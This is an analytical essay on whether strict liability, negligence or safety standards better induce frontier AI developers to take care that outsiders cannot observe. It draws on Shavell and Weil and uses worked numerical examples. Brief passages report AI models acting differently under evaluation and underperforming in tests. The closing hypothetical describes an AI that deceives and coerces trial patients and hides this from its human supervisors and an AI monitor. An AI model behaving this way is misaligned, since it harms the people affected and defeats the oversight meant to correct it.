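# Liability versus safety standards when AI developers' care cannot be observed

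## Why a developer's care is hard to observe, and two ways to respond

A company that trains and sells an advanced AI system can harm people who have never used it. Someone may use the system to commit fraud, or an AI agent may damage a stranger's computer network. Governments have two long-standing ways to give such a company a reason to prevent harm. An ex-ante standard is a rule that requires specified precautions before any harm occurs, such as a speed limit or a requirement that factories install smoke scrubbers. Ex-post liability is a duty to pay damages after harm has occurred. Drivers are subject to both, since they must obey speed limits and pay for the injury if they hit a pedestrian. Since about 1970, economists and legal scholars have studied liability as a way to prevent accidents.

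With AI, the choice between liability and safety standards depends heavily on who knows what. A regulator can order a developer to test its models thoroughly, but someone outside the company can hardly tell thorough testing from testing that only looks thorough.

### Care, activity level and externality

Care is the money, time or speed a developer gives up to make harm less likely or less severe. A developer takes care when it pays a team to attack a model before release, or delays the release by a month so the team can finish. Activity level is how much of the risky activity the developer does, such as how many models it trains or how many agents it deploys. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains the difference with driving, where activity level is the number of miles driven and care is how cautiously one drives them.

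The two need separate names because care seldom eliminates a risk. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey by a Harvard professor of law and economics, describes a factory that still pollutes a little after installing scrubbers, and pollutes more as it produces more. A rule requiring scrubbers gives the owner no reason to produce less.

The market gives sellers some motive for care. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, points out that customers who know a product is dangerous will pay less for it, so the seller bears part of the cost of its own carelessness. Third parties don't buy the product, so they can't put this pressure on the seller. Harm to them that the developer does not pay for is an externality, which Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, regards as the core policy problem of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems).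 His example is a system that helps terrorists build a bioweapon. The developer collects the revenue from releasing the system early, while most of the added risk falls on people who have no say in the release.

Competition makes this worse. A company that delays a release for further testing may lose market share to less cautious rivals, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped prepare.

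### What outsiders can see, and what they can prove

Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how their models did on internal tests. They keep much of this private, sometimes for good reasons such as security or protecting trade secrets. They also have internal systems more capable than any the public can use, so an outsider who examines a released product may miss the risks of the unreleased ones.

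Developers leave out details that outsiders need to judge what they publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results. When a developer lets outside assessors in, it usually does so under a private contract, and it can influence what they examine, when, and what they publish. The paper calls for independent auditors with much deeper access and ranks possible audits on four levels of assurance. The lowest level matches the best current practice. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and according to the paper, the top two levels are not yet feasible. So as of January 2026, a clean report from an outside assessor still rested partly on trust in the developer.

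Economists call this a hidden-action problem, in which one party's action affects another party who cannot observe it or cannot prove it. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a stolen car. The insurer cannot tell whether the owner forgot to lock it or was unlucky enough to attract an expert thief. Similarly, an AI accident may follow either careless testing or careful testing combined with bad luck, and a developer with a spotless record may just have been lucky so far.

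Some kinds of care are harder to observe than others. Nobody outside a company can see how many hours its researchers spend probing a model for deception, or how candidly they report what they find. Two developers could publish the same reassuring paragraph about the same kind of test, and a reader couldn't tell that one had spent months trying to find a fault while the other had spent an afternoon on prompts its staff expected the model to handle well.

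Outsiders can observe other aspects of a developer's care but could not prove them in court. Suppose a testing firm works alongside a developer's staff for two weeks under a confidentiality agreement. The testers learn that managers treat their warnings as a formality, and that testing will stop on the launch date even if questions remain open. But they could offer a judge only their impressions of meetings, which the developer's staff would describe differently.

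Outsiders can verify some kinds of care. A safety framework is a document describing how a developer plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. Anyone can check that the document exists, when it appeared and whether it covers deception. A computer log can show that staff ran a named test on a given day. An outsider cannot tell from either how hard the company tried. Hidden care here means care that a regulator, court or insurer cannot observe, or can observe but not prove.

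Lind and Nyström (2007), in *"Observable" and "verifiable"*, think that economists draw too sharp a line between observing and proving. They take a stock example of effort that an employer can see but supposedly cannot prove, that of a university teacher, and imagine a professor who hires two lecturers for identical courses. One updates the syllabus and handouts and consults colleagues, while the other reuses last year's material and copies an exam from another university's website. They argue that everything that led the professor to notice the difference could also go before a judge, including the documents themselves, students' evaluations, computer logs and colleagues' testimony under oath. They add, citing legal scholars, that a civil court does not need certainty and weighs one side's evidence against the other's. On their account, if effort cannot be proved, it is because the parties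 chose at the start not to pay for the records that would have proved it.

This is a fair objection, and a legal duty to keep test logs and internal messages would make some of an AI developer's care observable, but not all of it. Lind and Nyström begin with effort that the employer has already noticed, whereas outsiders never notice much of a developer's care. The developer also decides what its staff write down, and a log of ten thousand test prompts does not establish that they were the prompts most likely to expose a problem.

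### What standards, negligence and strict liability require

A regulator who cannot observe a developer's effort might regulate the result instead. This would be a performance-based standard, which prescribes an outcome and leaves the means to the firm, whereas a technology-based standard prescribes a device or procedure. With a performance-based standard, the regulator would not need to observe care if someone could measure how safe a model is. At present the measurements are poor, and even the developer may not know how safe its model is. Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release do not reliably identify dangerous capabilities, that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that in experiments some models have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere.

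Regulators can also require a firm to plan for and manage its own risks, and then inspect how it does so. *Management-Based Regulation: Prescribing Private Management to Achieve Public Goals* recommends this approach where firms differ from one another and their outputs are hard to monitor, which describes AI developers well. The article also warns that people will disagree about what counts as good management. Safety frameworks are a version of this approach, and that ambiguity again makes care hard to observe, because a company can have an admirable plan and follow it half-heartedly.

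Liability has two basic forms. Under negligence, an injurer pays only if a court finds that it took less than reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil shows how narrowly courts tend to examine negligence. If he runs someone over in his SUV, the court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. He expects courts to treat AI cases the same way. A developer that had done the standard tests and safety training would probably escape liability if a criminal then got round the safeguards and ran a large scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak.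 Weil is a leading advocate of strict liability for AI, and this is his prediction of how courts would rule.

These rules differ in what an outsider must observe. To write and enforce a good ex-ante standard, a regulator has to know which precautions are worth their cost and see whether the developer took them, before anything has gone wrong. In a negligence case, the court has to work out how much care would have been reasonable, then observe both the care the developer took and the harm. Under strict liability, the court only has to observe the harm and establish that the developer caused it.

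So a court applying the negligence rule faces much of the same difficulty as a regulator. Shavell notes that a court cannot include in its definition of reasonable care a precaution that it cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. An injurer who wants only to avoid being found negligent will take the precautions that a court can check and skimp on the rest. Shavell makes the same point about research and development, which is hard to include in any standard of care. This matters for AI because many of the precautions we would want do not exist yet. Weil argues that negligence gives a developer reason to adopt established safety practices but not to look for new ones. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm whether or not it was negligent, so it has a reason to consider every precaution available to it, including those that no one else can observe.

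### The question, and what could go wrong

Weil thinks that when developers' care is hidden, making them pay for harm largely does what a standard cannot, and he would make liability the main instrument of AI policy. He was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who give liability a smaller role, chiefly filling gaps until legislators pass proper regulation. In his view, a regulator has to guess at the size of the risk and the cost of each precaution early and with poor information, whereas a jury can study a particular system that has failed in a particular way.

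*In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation*, a law review article, gives a general reply to this kind of argument. It grants that waiting until after the event yields useful information, but argues that the social cost of waiting can be prohibitive, especially when the firms that cause the harm have limited liability, so their owners can lose no more than they invested.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) helps to show why reasonable people disagree about whether to use liability or regulation for AI. Shavell named four factors that should decide between them: whether private parties know more about the risk than the authorities do, whether they could pay for the harm in full, whether they might never face a suit, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that societies had mostly chosen sensibly, leaving ordinary accidents to liability and regulating serious hazards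 to health and the environment directly. Frontier AI fits neither group, because developers know far more than any regulator, which favours liability, but the worst harms could exceed anything they could pay, which favours regulation.

The case for liability is strongest in an idealised world. According to Trout, economists' proofs that liability leads to the right amount of care assume that everyone is rational and well informed, nobody has insurance, and the courts work as intended. Four departures from these assumptions matter most for AI.

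- A developer with too few assets to pay full damages, which lawyers call judgment-proof, has no financial reason to care about the part of the harm that it could never pay for.
- Some harms are so large that no award could compensate for them, and the worst might leave no working court in which to sue.
- A victim has to show that a particular developer caused the harm, although application builders, users and criminals may all have had a hand in it.
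- A developer that buys insurance passes the loss to an insurer, which may be no better than a regulator at seeing how much care the developer takes.

Nobody can run the direct test, which would put some AI developers under strict liability and others under a safety standard and then count the catastrophes. We have to rely on other kinds of evidence, which are useful for different questions. Economic theory can show that a rule would produce the right amount of care if firms and courts behave as the model assumes, and which assumption matters most, but it can't show that real firms behave that way. Statutes and court decisions establish what a plaintiff has to prove. Finding out whether the threat of a suit changed what firms did before an accident requires data on their behaviour.

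Laboratory experiments let researchers change only the liability rule, but the stakes are small and the subjects are not running companies. Statistics from other industries involve real firms and real money, but other things usually change along with the law, and an industry with enough accidents to count differs from one whose worst accident may happen only once. The history of insurance for nuclear plants and cyberattacks provides evidence on a narrower question, whether a private company with its own money at risk has observed more than a regulator could. Developers' financial accounts and the insurance policies on sale in 2026 help estimate how much a developer could pay, and recent bills show what lawmakers expect a court, an agency or an auditor to observe.

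## How strict liability can induce care that nobody observes

### The cost model

Let x be what a developer spends on care in a year, including the value of time lost to delayed releases. Let L be the harm an accident would cause, and p(x) the chance of an accident that year. This chance falls as the developer spends more, though each extra dollar usually reduces it by less than the one before. The expected harm is p(x)L. For example, a 1% chance of losing $100 is an expected harm of $1.

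Society bears both the cost of care and the expected harm, so the best level of care is the one that minimises

x + p(x)L.

The combined cost of care and expected harm is lowest when one more dollar of care would reduce expected harm by exactly one dollar. Each dollar spent before that point prevents more than a dollar of expected harm, and each dollar after it prevents less. Some risk nearly always remains at that point.

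If a developer faces no liability or regulation, and its customers don't care about harm to strangers, its only cost is x, so it will spend nothing on care. Under strict liability, it also pays L for each accident it causes, an average of p(x)L a year. The developer then wants to minimise x + p(x)L, which is also the total cost to society, so it chooses the level of care that is best for society. According to Shavell's 2005 survey, John Prather Brown first proved this in 1973.

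Nobody outside the company has to measure x. More care means fewer accidents, so it lowers the damages the developer expects to pay, whether or not anyone sees the care. According to the survey, the proof still works when x stands for many precautions, some visible and some hidden. It also works if care makes accidents milder instead of rarer.

A tax would not induce hidden care as strict liability does. To charge each developer a yearly tax equal to its expected harm, the government would need to know p(x), which depends on that care. If it instead charged every developer the industry average, a developer that took more hidden care would pay the same tax as before.

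Weil regards this as the main advantage of liability for AI. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he told Filan that liability leaves the developer to find out which steps make a system safe, so the government does not need to know. He doubts that even the leading companies know yet, so the best precaution may be to wait six months until researchers have better tools for examining how a model works inside. A rule that required the right delay for each model would be hard to write, but a developer that expects to pay for any harm can weigh the delay like any other cost.

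### A worked example

Suppose an accident would cause $2bn of harm, and a developer can choose between three levels of care. The figures are invented.

| Level of care | Yearly spending | Yearly chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 4% | $80m | $80m |
| Moderate | $20m | 2% | $40m | $60m |
| High | $35m | 1% | $20m | $55m |

High care is best, because the last $15m spent on care reduces the expected harm by $20m. A developer that has to pay for all the harm bears the total costs in the final column, so it chooses high care.

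Now suppose that moderate care consists of things an inspector can verify, such as running a list of named tests before release and keeping a log of incidents. High care costs another $15m, which pays for experienced researchers to spend months looking for faults that the named tests miss. A regulator can enforce a rule that requires moderate care. If the rule requires high care, the developer can hire the researchers, give them other work for most of the year and file much the same report. So a developer that faces only the standard and pays no damages spends only $20m on care. An accident is then twice as likely as with high care, and society is $5m a year worse off.

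The standard still reduces the total cost from $80m to $60m, four-fifths of the possible $25m saving. Strict liability can add more when more of the useful care is hidden. If an inspector could verify nothing, the standard would save nothing and strict liability would save the full $25m.

### Why negligence shares the regulator's problem

If a court could see all of a developer's care, a negligence rule would work just as well in this example. The court would define reasonable care as high care. A developer that spent $35m would owe nothing after an accident, while one that spent $20m would also expect to pay $40m a year in damages, so the developer would choose high care.

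But the court judges the developer's care after the fact and depends on the victim's lawyers to say what the developer should have done differently. The lawyers can point to a named test that the developer skipped. They will find it much harder to show that its researchers could have looked more carefully, and they can't point to an experiment that nobody has thought of. If they can't identify anything beyond moderate care, the court will treat moderate care as reasonable. The table shows what the developer expects to pay each year for care and damages combined under each rule.

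| Level of care | Standard alone | Negligence, last $15m hidden | Negligence, all care visible | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not allowed | $80m | $80m | $80m |
| Moderate | $20m | $20m | $60m | $60m |
| High | $35m | $35m | $35m | $55m |

The developer chooses the cheapest option in each column. It takes only moderate care under the safety standard, and also under negligence when the last $15m of spending on care is hidden.

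Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, explained that the same problem affects any decision that courts, for whatever reason, leave out of their definition of reasonable care.

### How much of the activity to do

The 1980 article was mainly about activity levels. Shavell's example is a motorist who drives with reasonable care but still has some chance of hitting a pedestrian. Under negligence, he would not have to pay for the injury, so he has no reason to count the danger to pedestrians when deciding whether to make a trip, and he will drive too much. Under strict liability, he would have to pay, so he makes the trip only if it is worth more to him than its cost, including the expected cost of injuring someone.

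In the cost model's notation, each repetition of the activity costs society x + p(x)L. People should repeat it until the benefit of one more repetition falls to that amount. Under negligence, a person who takes reasonable care pays only x each time, and so continues until the benefit falls to x. The more harm an activity causes despite reasonable care, the more people will overdo it.

Suppose the figures in the example apply to each model that a developer keeps in service for a year, and the developer is considering adding a model that would bring in $45m and be worth the same amount to society. The developer should not release it, because even with high care it would cost society $55m. Under strict liability the developer would lose $10m on the release, so it would hold the model back. Under negligence, with the last $15m of care hidden, the developer would spend $20m on care and make $25m,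 so it would release the model, even though the model would cost society $60m and be worth only $45m.

A firm that sells to the public passes these costs on in its prices. In Shavell's example, taxi drivers who become strictly liable for hitting pedestrians raise their fares to cover the expected damages, and people take fewer taxis. An AI developer under strict liability would charge more for its riskier services, and the customers who valued them least would stop buying.

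In principle, a court could include the activity level in its definition of reasonable care. It would then have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, or how much an industry ought to produce, and Shavell doubted that courts could do this well. He also cited the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky's point that too many firms might enter an industry even if a court set the right output for each one. A court hearing a case against one AI developer cannot rule on how many developers there should be.

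Shavell thought his analysis helped explain why the law applies strict liability to some activities, such as keeping wild animals. These activities are distinctive and dangerous, while the people they endanger are going about their lives. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) similarly describes the modern American doctrine as covering unusual activities that create a high risk of harm even when people take reasonable care. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), Shavell objects to the requirement that the activity be unusual. His objection matters for AI because, if agents became as ordinary as cars, a court could decide that running them was too common for strict liability, even though wider use would mean more accidents.

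So far we have assumed that victims cannot protect themselves, but in practice a hospital might be able to stop an AI agent from damaging its network by installing a security update. If the developer must compensate the hospital in full whatever the hospital does, the hospital has less reason to install it. The usual solution is to deny damages to careless victims, but a court then has to judge the victim's care, so strict liability loses some of the advantage it has when care is hidden. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on care and harm can also give both sides the right activity level, because each would have to bear the whole loss and they can't both do so. For frontier AI, it seems more important to influence how many models developers release than how many networks hospitals run, which favours strict liability.

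### Shavell's four determinants

The worked example shows roughly how much each of the four factors in Shavell's 1984 article can affect the choice between liability and regulation.

First, a regulator may not know which precaution works and may order the wrong one. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, thought that a draft of the European Union's AI Act made this mistake. The draft required the data used to train and test certain systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". They argued that these criteria conflict with basic statistical ideas in machine learning, and they proposed liability as the main way to regulate AI. A developer under strict liability can ignore a useless precaution and spend the money on a better one.

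But the government sometimes knows more than the victims. Shavell's survey gives the example of people who breathe in a carcinogen they can't see or smell, and never learn who harmed them. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent message may likewise never find out that an AI system wrote it, or whose system it was.

Ability to pay matters because a developer that could never pay $2bn has no reason to act as if it would have to.

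The developer may also take less care if some accidents don't lead to a successful suit. Suppose victims sue successfully after only half of all accidents. The developer's expected damages fall by half, so its total costs become $40m with no care, $40m with moderate care and $45m with high care. It therefore gains nothing from moderate care and would lose money by choosing high care. A regulator doesn't have this problem, because it can act without waiting for a victim to sue.

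Administrative costs are the fourth determinant. Shavell's survey cites estimates, mostly from the 1980s, that the liability system spends a dollar or more on lawyers, courts and the parties' time for every dollar that victims receive. At that rate, a $2bn award would add another $2bn in costs. If the yearly chance of an accident is 1%, that averages $20m a year, four times the $5m that strict liability saved compared with the standard.

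One enormous case would probably cost much less, in proportion, than thousands of suits over car accidents. Still, if the regulator cost nothing to run, the case would have to cost less than $500m for strict liability to do better in this example. But regulators have to pay their inspectors every year, whether or not there is an accident.

### The case for negligence

Courts have one advantage over regulators in observing care. Shavell (2012) points out that a regulator checks firms' behaviour whether or not they have done harm, while a court applying the negligence rule examines a firm only after harm has occurred. With moderate care, the developer in the example has an accident about once in fifty years. For the same average cost, a court could therefore spend fifty times as much on its one investigation as a regulator spends on each yearly inspection. The court might discover that the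 researchers the developer hired to find faults spent most of the year on something else. A court may thus observe some care that a regulator cannot, and to that extent negligence works better than a standard.

Negligence also gives a developer a stronger incentive to take whatever care the court can see. Under strict liability, the developer in the example saves only $5m a year by moving from moderate to high care, because it pays for accidents either way. Under negligence, if the court can see all its care, it saves $25m a year, because high care frees it from damages. A developer that somewhat misjudges its risk is therefore less likely to choose the wrong level of care under negligence.

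It isn't obvious whether strict liability or negligence costs more to run. Strict liability probably leads to more suits, since a victim can recover without showing fault. But each negligence suit tends to cost more, because the two sides have to argue about what the developer did and whether it was reasonable.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, makes a different argument for negligence, based on what insurance costs the public. Many legal scholars think victims will usually be unable to prove negligence or a product defect because they can't find out how the AI system reached its decision. These scholars conclude that companies selling AI should be strictly liable for the injuries their products cause. Geistfeld replies that many victims already have their own insurance.

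Suppose a delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's leg. She already pays for health insurance that covers the hospital bill. Under strict liability, the company's insurer must cover the same injury, and the company raises its prices to pay the premium, so the public pays for two policies against one loss. Geistfeld argues that strict liability can make AI safer and still leave the people it is supposed to protect worse off, if the extra safety is worth less to them than the cost of the extra insurance.

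This is a serious argument, and it may have some influence in practice, since Geistfeld is also the reporter (lead drafter) for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI. In the worked example, strict liability is worth $5m a year more than negligence when the last $15m of care is hidden. If the duplicate insurance cost the public more than that, negligence would be the better rule. Which rule is better therefore depends on the kind of harm the AI causes. Health insurance covers much of the cost of a broken leg, so the duplication could be large for injuries of that kind. If AI systems mostly cause harm that victims' own insurance doesn't cover, there is less duplication.

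Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* reaches the opposite conclusion by looking at how people insure themselves. Health and disability insurers don't charge customers more for using risky AI products, so customers have no financial reason to avoid them. If AI companies had to pay for injuries, they would charge more for riskier products, and customers would have a reason to avoid them. Logue limits his proposal to cases where, among other conditions, the remaining risk of physical harm is insurable and falls on people individually, so it isn't designed for an accident that injures thousands at once. He would replace lawsuits with a scheme like workers' compensation, which pays fixed benefits without a trial. That might answer part of the objection about cost, but if the benefits were lower than the harm, companies would take less care than they should.

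Uncertainty about what courts will consider reasonable can lead a developer to take too little care or too much. Suppose the developer thinks there is a one in four chance that a court would find moderate care negligent, and no chance that it would find high care negligent. With moderate care, the developer expects to pay $20m for care and $10m in damages. This $30m total is less than the $35m that high care would cost, so the developer chooses moderate care.

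Now suppose the developer expects much stricter courts, with an even chance of finding even high care negligent. With high care, it expects to pay $45m in total. For another $5m it could commission outside reports that reduce the risk only from 1% to 0.9% but would be sure to satisfy a court. It buys the reports, so $5m is spent to prevent $2m of expected harm. Under strict liability the developer would not buy them, because they would save it only $2m in expected damages. A vague negligence rule can therefore lead a developer to overspend on care that a court will see and neglect the rest.

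Mistakes by courts may also discourage useful activity. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that unpredictable litigation deters firms from entering an industry or developing new products. This is especially harmful when society gains more from an activity than the firm does. They propose that the government set safety standards in advance and reduce, or sometimes remove, the liability of firms that comply. Strict liability can discourage useful activity even if courts make no mistakes. Suppose the extra model in the earlier example brought its developer $45m and also gave other people $20m of benefits that they did not pay for. The model would be worth releasing, because its benefits of $65m exceed its costs of $55m, but a strictly liable developer would hold it back because it would receive only $45m. The proposed remedy, however, can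 reduce care that nobody observes. If compliance removed all liability, the developer would meet the standard and never spend the last $15m.

### What the result assumes

Strict liability leads to the right amount of care only if the developer counts all of the expected harm. Let k be the share it counts, so that it minimises x + k·p(x)L. In the worked example, high care costs an extra $15m and reduces the expected harm by $20m, so the developer chooses it only if k is more than 75%. If k is below 50%, the developer takes no care.

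The value of k is lower when the developer has too few assets to pay, when victims cannot prove that the developer caused the harm, or when damages are smaller than the harm. Shavell notes that courts tend to base damages for a death on the earnings the person would have had, so awards for children and elderly people are low.

Insurance can reduce k too. If an insurer can see how careful the developer is and sets the premium accordingly, the developer still has a reason to take care. If the insurer can't see this, the developer bears only the uninsured part of the loss. In the example, a developer that insured more than a quarter of the loss with such an insurer would take only moderate care.

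These shortfalls compound, even when each is small. If victims successfully sue after 90% of accidents, courts award damages equal to 90% of the harm, and the developer believes its risks are 90% of their true size, then k is about 73% and the developer takes only moderate care.

Random errors in awards matter less than systematic ones. As Weil told Filan, juries need not be accurate in each case so long as their awards aren't consistently too high or too low, because a developer responds to what it expects to pay on average. This assumes that the developer treats a 1% chance of paying $2bn as a cost of $20m. A manager who expects to leave the company before any accident happens may give that cost less weight.

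The result also assumes that a developer's care reduces only its own accidents. If a developer discovered a method that made every company's models safer, society would gain more than the developer saved in damages, so strict liability would give it some incentive to do the research, but not enough.

Perhaps the most demanding assumption for AI is that the developer estimates its own risk correctly. Strict liability leaves the choice of care to the party that knows the most about the system, but even that party may know little about a new kind of system. If an accident happens only once in a hundred years, the developer has almost no chance to learn from experience. Competition may make this worse, since the companies most eager to release a model are likely to include those that most underestimate its dangers. In the example, a developer that estimates its risks at less than three-quarters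 of their true size stops at moderate care. If it estimates them at less than half, it takes no care, although a standard would have made it spend the first $20m.

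## When the developer cannot pay, or no award could be large enough

A developer that estimates its risk correctly may still ignore part of the harm, because it cannot lose more than it has. Let A be the amount it could lose. If an accident causes harm L, a strictly liable developer pays L or A, whichever is smaller, so it minimises

x + p(x)·min(L, A).

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the example of someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm. The other $70,000 makes no difference to him, since he would lose everything even if the harm were only $30,000.

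### How assets affect care

In the earlier example, an accident causes $2bn of harm. Moving from no care to moderate care costs $20m a year and cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 4% to 2%. If a developer has only A to lose, and A is less than $2bn, moderate care reduces its expected yearly loss by 2% of A. That is more than $20m only if A is more than $1bn. High care costs another $15m a year and cuts the chance by one more percentage point, so it is worthwhile only if A is more than $1.5bn. A developer with more than $1.5bn to lose therefore takes high care, one with $1bn to $1.5bn takes moderate care, and one with less than $1bn takes none.

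The steps are abrupt because the example has only three levels of care. Shavell proved that if injurers can choose any level, the poorest take no care, and care then rises steadily with assets.

Limited assets also lead developers to release too many models. A developer with $500m at stake takes no care and expects to lose 4% of that, or $20m, a year. It will release any model that brings in more than $20m, even though a model run without care costs society $80m. Shavell imagined an electricity company with $100m in assets. Because the company could never pay more than $100m, it builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

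Negligence works better when the developer's assets are limited, because a developer that meets the court's standard pays no damages. Suppose the court can see all of the developer's care and demands high care. The developer can spend $35m and owe nothing, or spend nothing and face an expected loss of 4% of its assets, so it takes high care if it has more than $875m. If the court can't see the last $15m of care, it demands only moderate care, which costs $20m, and the developer complies if it has more than $500m.

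| Assets at stake | Strict liability | Negligence, all care visible | Negligence, last $15m hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $500m | None | None | None |
| $500m to $875m | None | None | Moderate |
| $875m to $1bn | None | High | Moderate |
| $1bn to $1.5bn | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Over $1.5bn | High | High | High if the court could see it, otherwise moderate |

In the bottom right-hand case, where the developer has more than $1.5bn, the last $15m of care is hidden, so the developer stops at moderate care. Strict liability produces more care than negligence with hidden care only for a developer with this much money, and it produces less for one with between $500m and $1bn. A safety standard would get moderate care from all of these developers, provided the regulator checked before release, but it would give them no reason to do less of the activity.

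A developer could buy insurance to let victims collect more than A, but it has little reason to. Suppose a developer with $500m takes high care. Full insurance would cost at least 1% of $2bn, or $20m a year, while without insurance the developer expects to lose only 1% of $500m, or $5m a year. The extra $15m would cover losses that otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell showed that a firm that cares only about its average return would buy no insurance, which is one reason legislatures sometimes require insurance or a minimum level of assets.

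A developer can also reduce A on purpose, for example by running its riskiest models through a subsidiary that owns very little, or by borrowing from lenders who would be repaid before accident victims. Shavell suggested making other parties liable too, such as a parent company, which helps if they have assets and some control over what the injurer does. He also considered criminal penalties, because someone with no money may still fear prison. But when care is hidden, a prosecutor would have the same difficulty proving a lack of care as a plaintiff would.

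Weil (2024) points out in *The limits of liability* that victims may also struggle to collect from a foreign developer with few assets in the victims' country. He suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's court judgments.

Another proposal, "shared residual liability", would make frontier AI firms bear part of the cost of each other's catastrophic failures (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Each firm would then gain from making its rivals safer, for instance by sharing alignment tools with them. An article on Lawfare presents the proposal as a response to the slowness of regulators, who may write a rule for models above a certain size just as smaller models acquire the same dangerous abilities. Rival firms probably know better than a regulator what good testing looks like, but they would still have to find out whether a competitor was doing it. Their combined funds could also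 fall short. For example, ten companies with $50bn each could together pay for only half of a $1tn catastrophe.

### When care uses up the money for victims

In Shavell's model, care is effort, such as paying attention while driving, and costs the injurer no money. Much of a developer's care, however, does cost money. Shavell acknowledged in a footnote that spending on care would leave less for damages, but he called the effect "not important" and left it out. Four years later, *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) showed that this effect could lead an injurer who might go bankrupt to take too much care rather than too little.

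Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, give a simple version of the argument. After spending x on care, a developer that cannot pay in full has only A − x left to lose, so it minimises

x + p(x)(A − x).

Suppose it spends one more dollar on care. If there is an accident anyway, the victims would have taken that dollar, so the developer is no worse off for having spent it. The dollar therefore costs the developer only 1 − p(x) on average. At the best level of care for the developer,

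−p′(x)(A − x) = 1 − p(x),

where −p′(x) is the amount by which one more dollar of care reduces the chance of an accident. The left side is what the developer saves in expected damages and the right side is what the dollar really costs it.

If the chance of an accident is 50%, a dollar of care costs the developer 50 cents, and the developer may buy more care than is best for society. If the chance is 1%, a dollar of care costs it 99 cents. For a catastrophe with a yearly chance of 0.01%, the discount is a hundredth of a cent on the dollar. Beard's effect could matter for a small firm with frequent accidents, but it does very little to correct a developer's incentives about rare disasters.

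When care costs money, the developer may even take less of it, because money already spent on care leaves the developer with less to protect. In the worked example, Beard's version lowers the assets needed for moderate care from $1bn to $980m, but raises those needed for high care from $1.5bn to about $1.505bn. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004) show in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* that a poor enough injurer takes less care when care costs money than when it takes only effort.

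Their more important result for AI concerns precautions that make an accident smaller without making it less likely. Suppose a system for shutting down runaway agents costs $5m a year and would halve the harm from an accident, from $2bn to $1bn. With a 1% yearly chance of an accident, the system saves society an average of $10m a year, so a developer should install it. But a developer with $1.4bn would lose all of it in an accident without the system and $1bn with it. The system would save that developer only $400m per accident, or $4m a year on average. That is less than the system costs, so the developer doesn't install it, even though it could then have paid its victims in full.

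The system is worth buying only if the developer has at least $1.5bn, and with less it spends nothing on precautions of this kind. A developer has no financial reason to spend anything on reducing a disaster's death toll from a million to 100,000 if either outcome would bankrupt it.

### Harms beyond any award

The largest AI companies could pay a $2bn award, but some harms would be too large for anyone to pay for. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that such harms account for most of the expected harm from AI. Some would bankrupt the developer and its insurer. After others, nobody could sue, because the courts would have stopped working or humanity would be extinct.

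In his 2024 interview with Filan, Weil said he understood that insurance policies usually covered at most about $10bn. US regulators value preventing a death at about $10m, so a policy of that size would cover roughly 1,000 deaths. Weil would start by assuming a low limit and let a developer raise it by showing that it could buy more cover. If a developer could insure against $100bn of harm, ordinary damages would be enough for any harm up to that amount.

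Suppose a developer with $50bn to lose runs a 0.01% chance each year of causing $1tn of harm. The expected harm is $100m a year, but the developer expects to lose only $5m, so it would refuse to spend $6m a year to remove the risk entirely.

Weil gives the example of a developer with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100bn. The bet is worth about $50bn to the developer. At $10m a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of that is an expected loss of $80bn, so the bet is bad for everyone else even if we ignore future generations.

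The way American courts value deaths makes this worse. Weil explains that in almost every state, nobody can sue for what a life was worth to the person who lost it. Relatives can sue for their own losses, and the estate can sue for pain and medical bills before death. Taken literally, these rules would set the damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero, because there would be no surviving relatives and no medical bills. Weil doubts that a court would apply the rules that strictly, but he would like legislatures to change them.

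### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes that courts make developers pay for catastrophes that did not happen, by awarding punitive damages after near misses. Punitive damages are added to compensation to punish or deter. A near miss is an accident small enough to compensate that could have been a catastrophe in slightly different circumstances.

In his reply to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot find enough willing patients, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and from another AI system that monitors it. A hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each, so ordinary damages would be $10m. But a system willing to deceive its supervisors might have waited and done something far worse. If the jury finds that deploying the system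 carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1tn, the expected harm was $2bn, and each of the hundred patients would receive $20m in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

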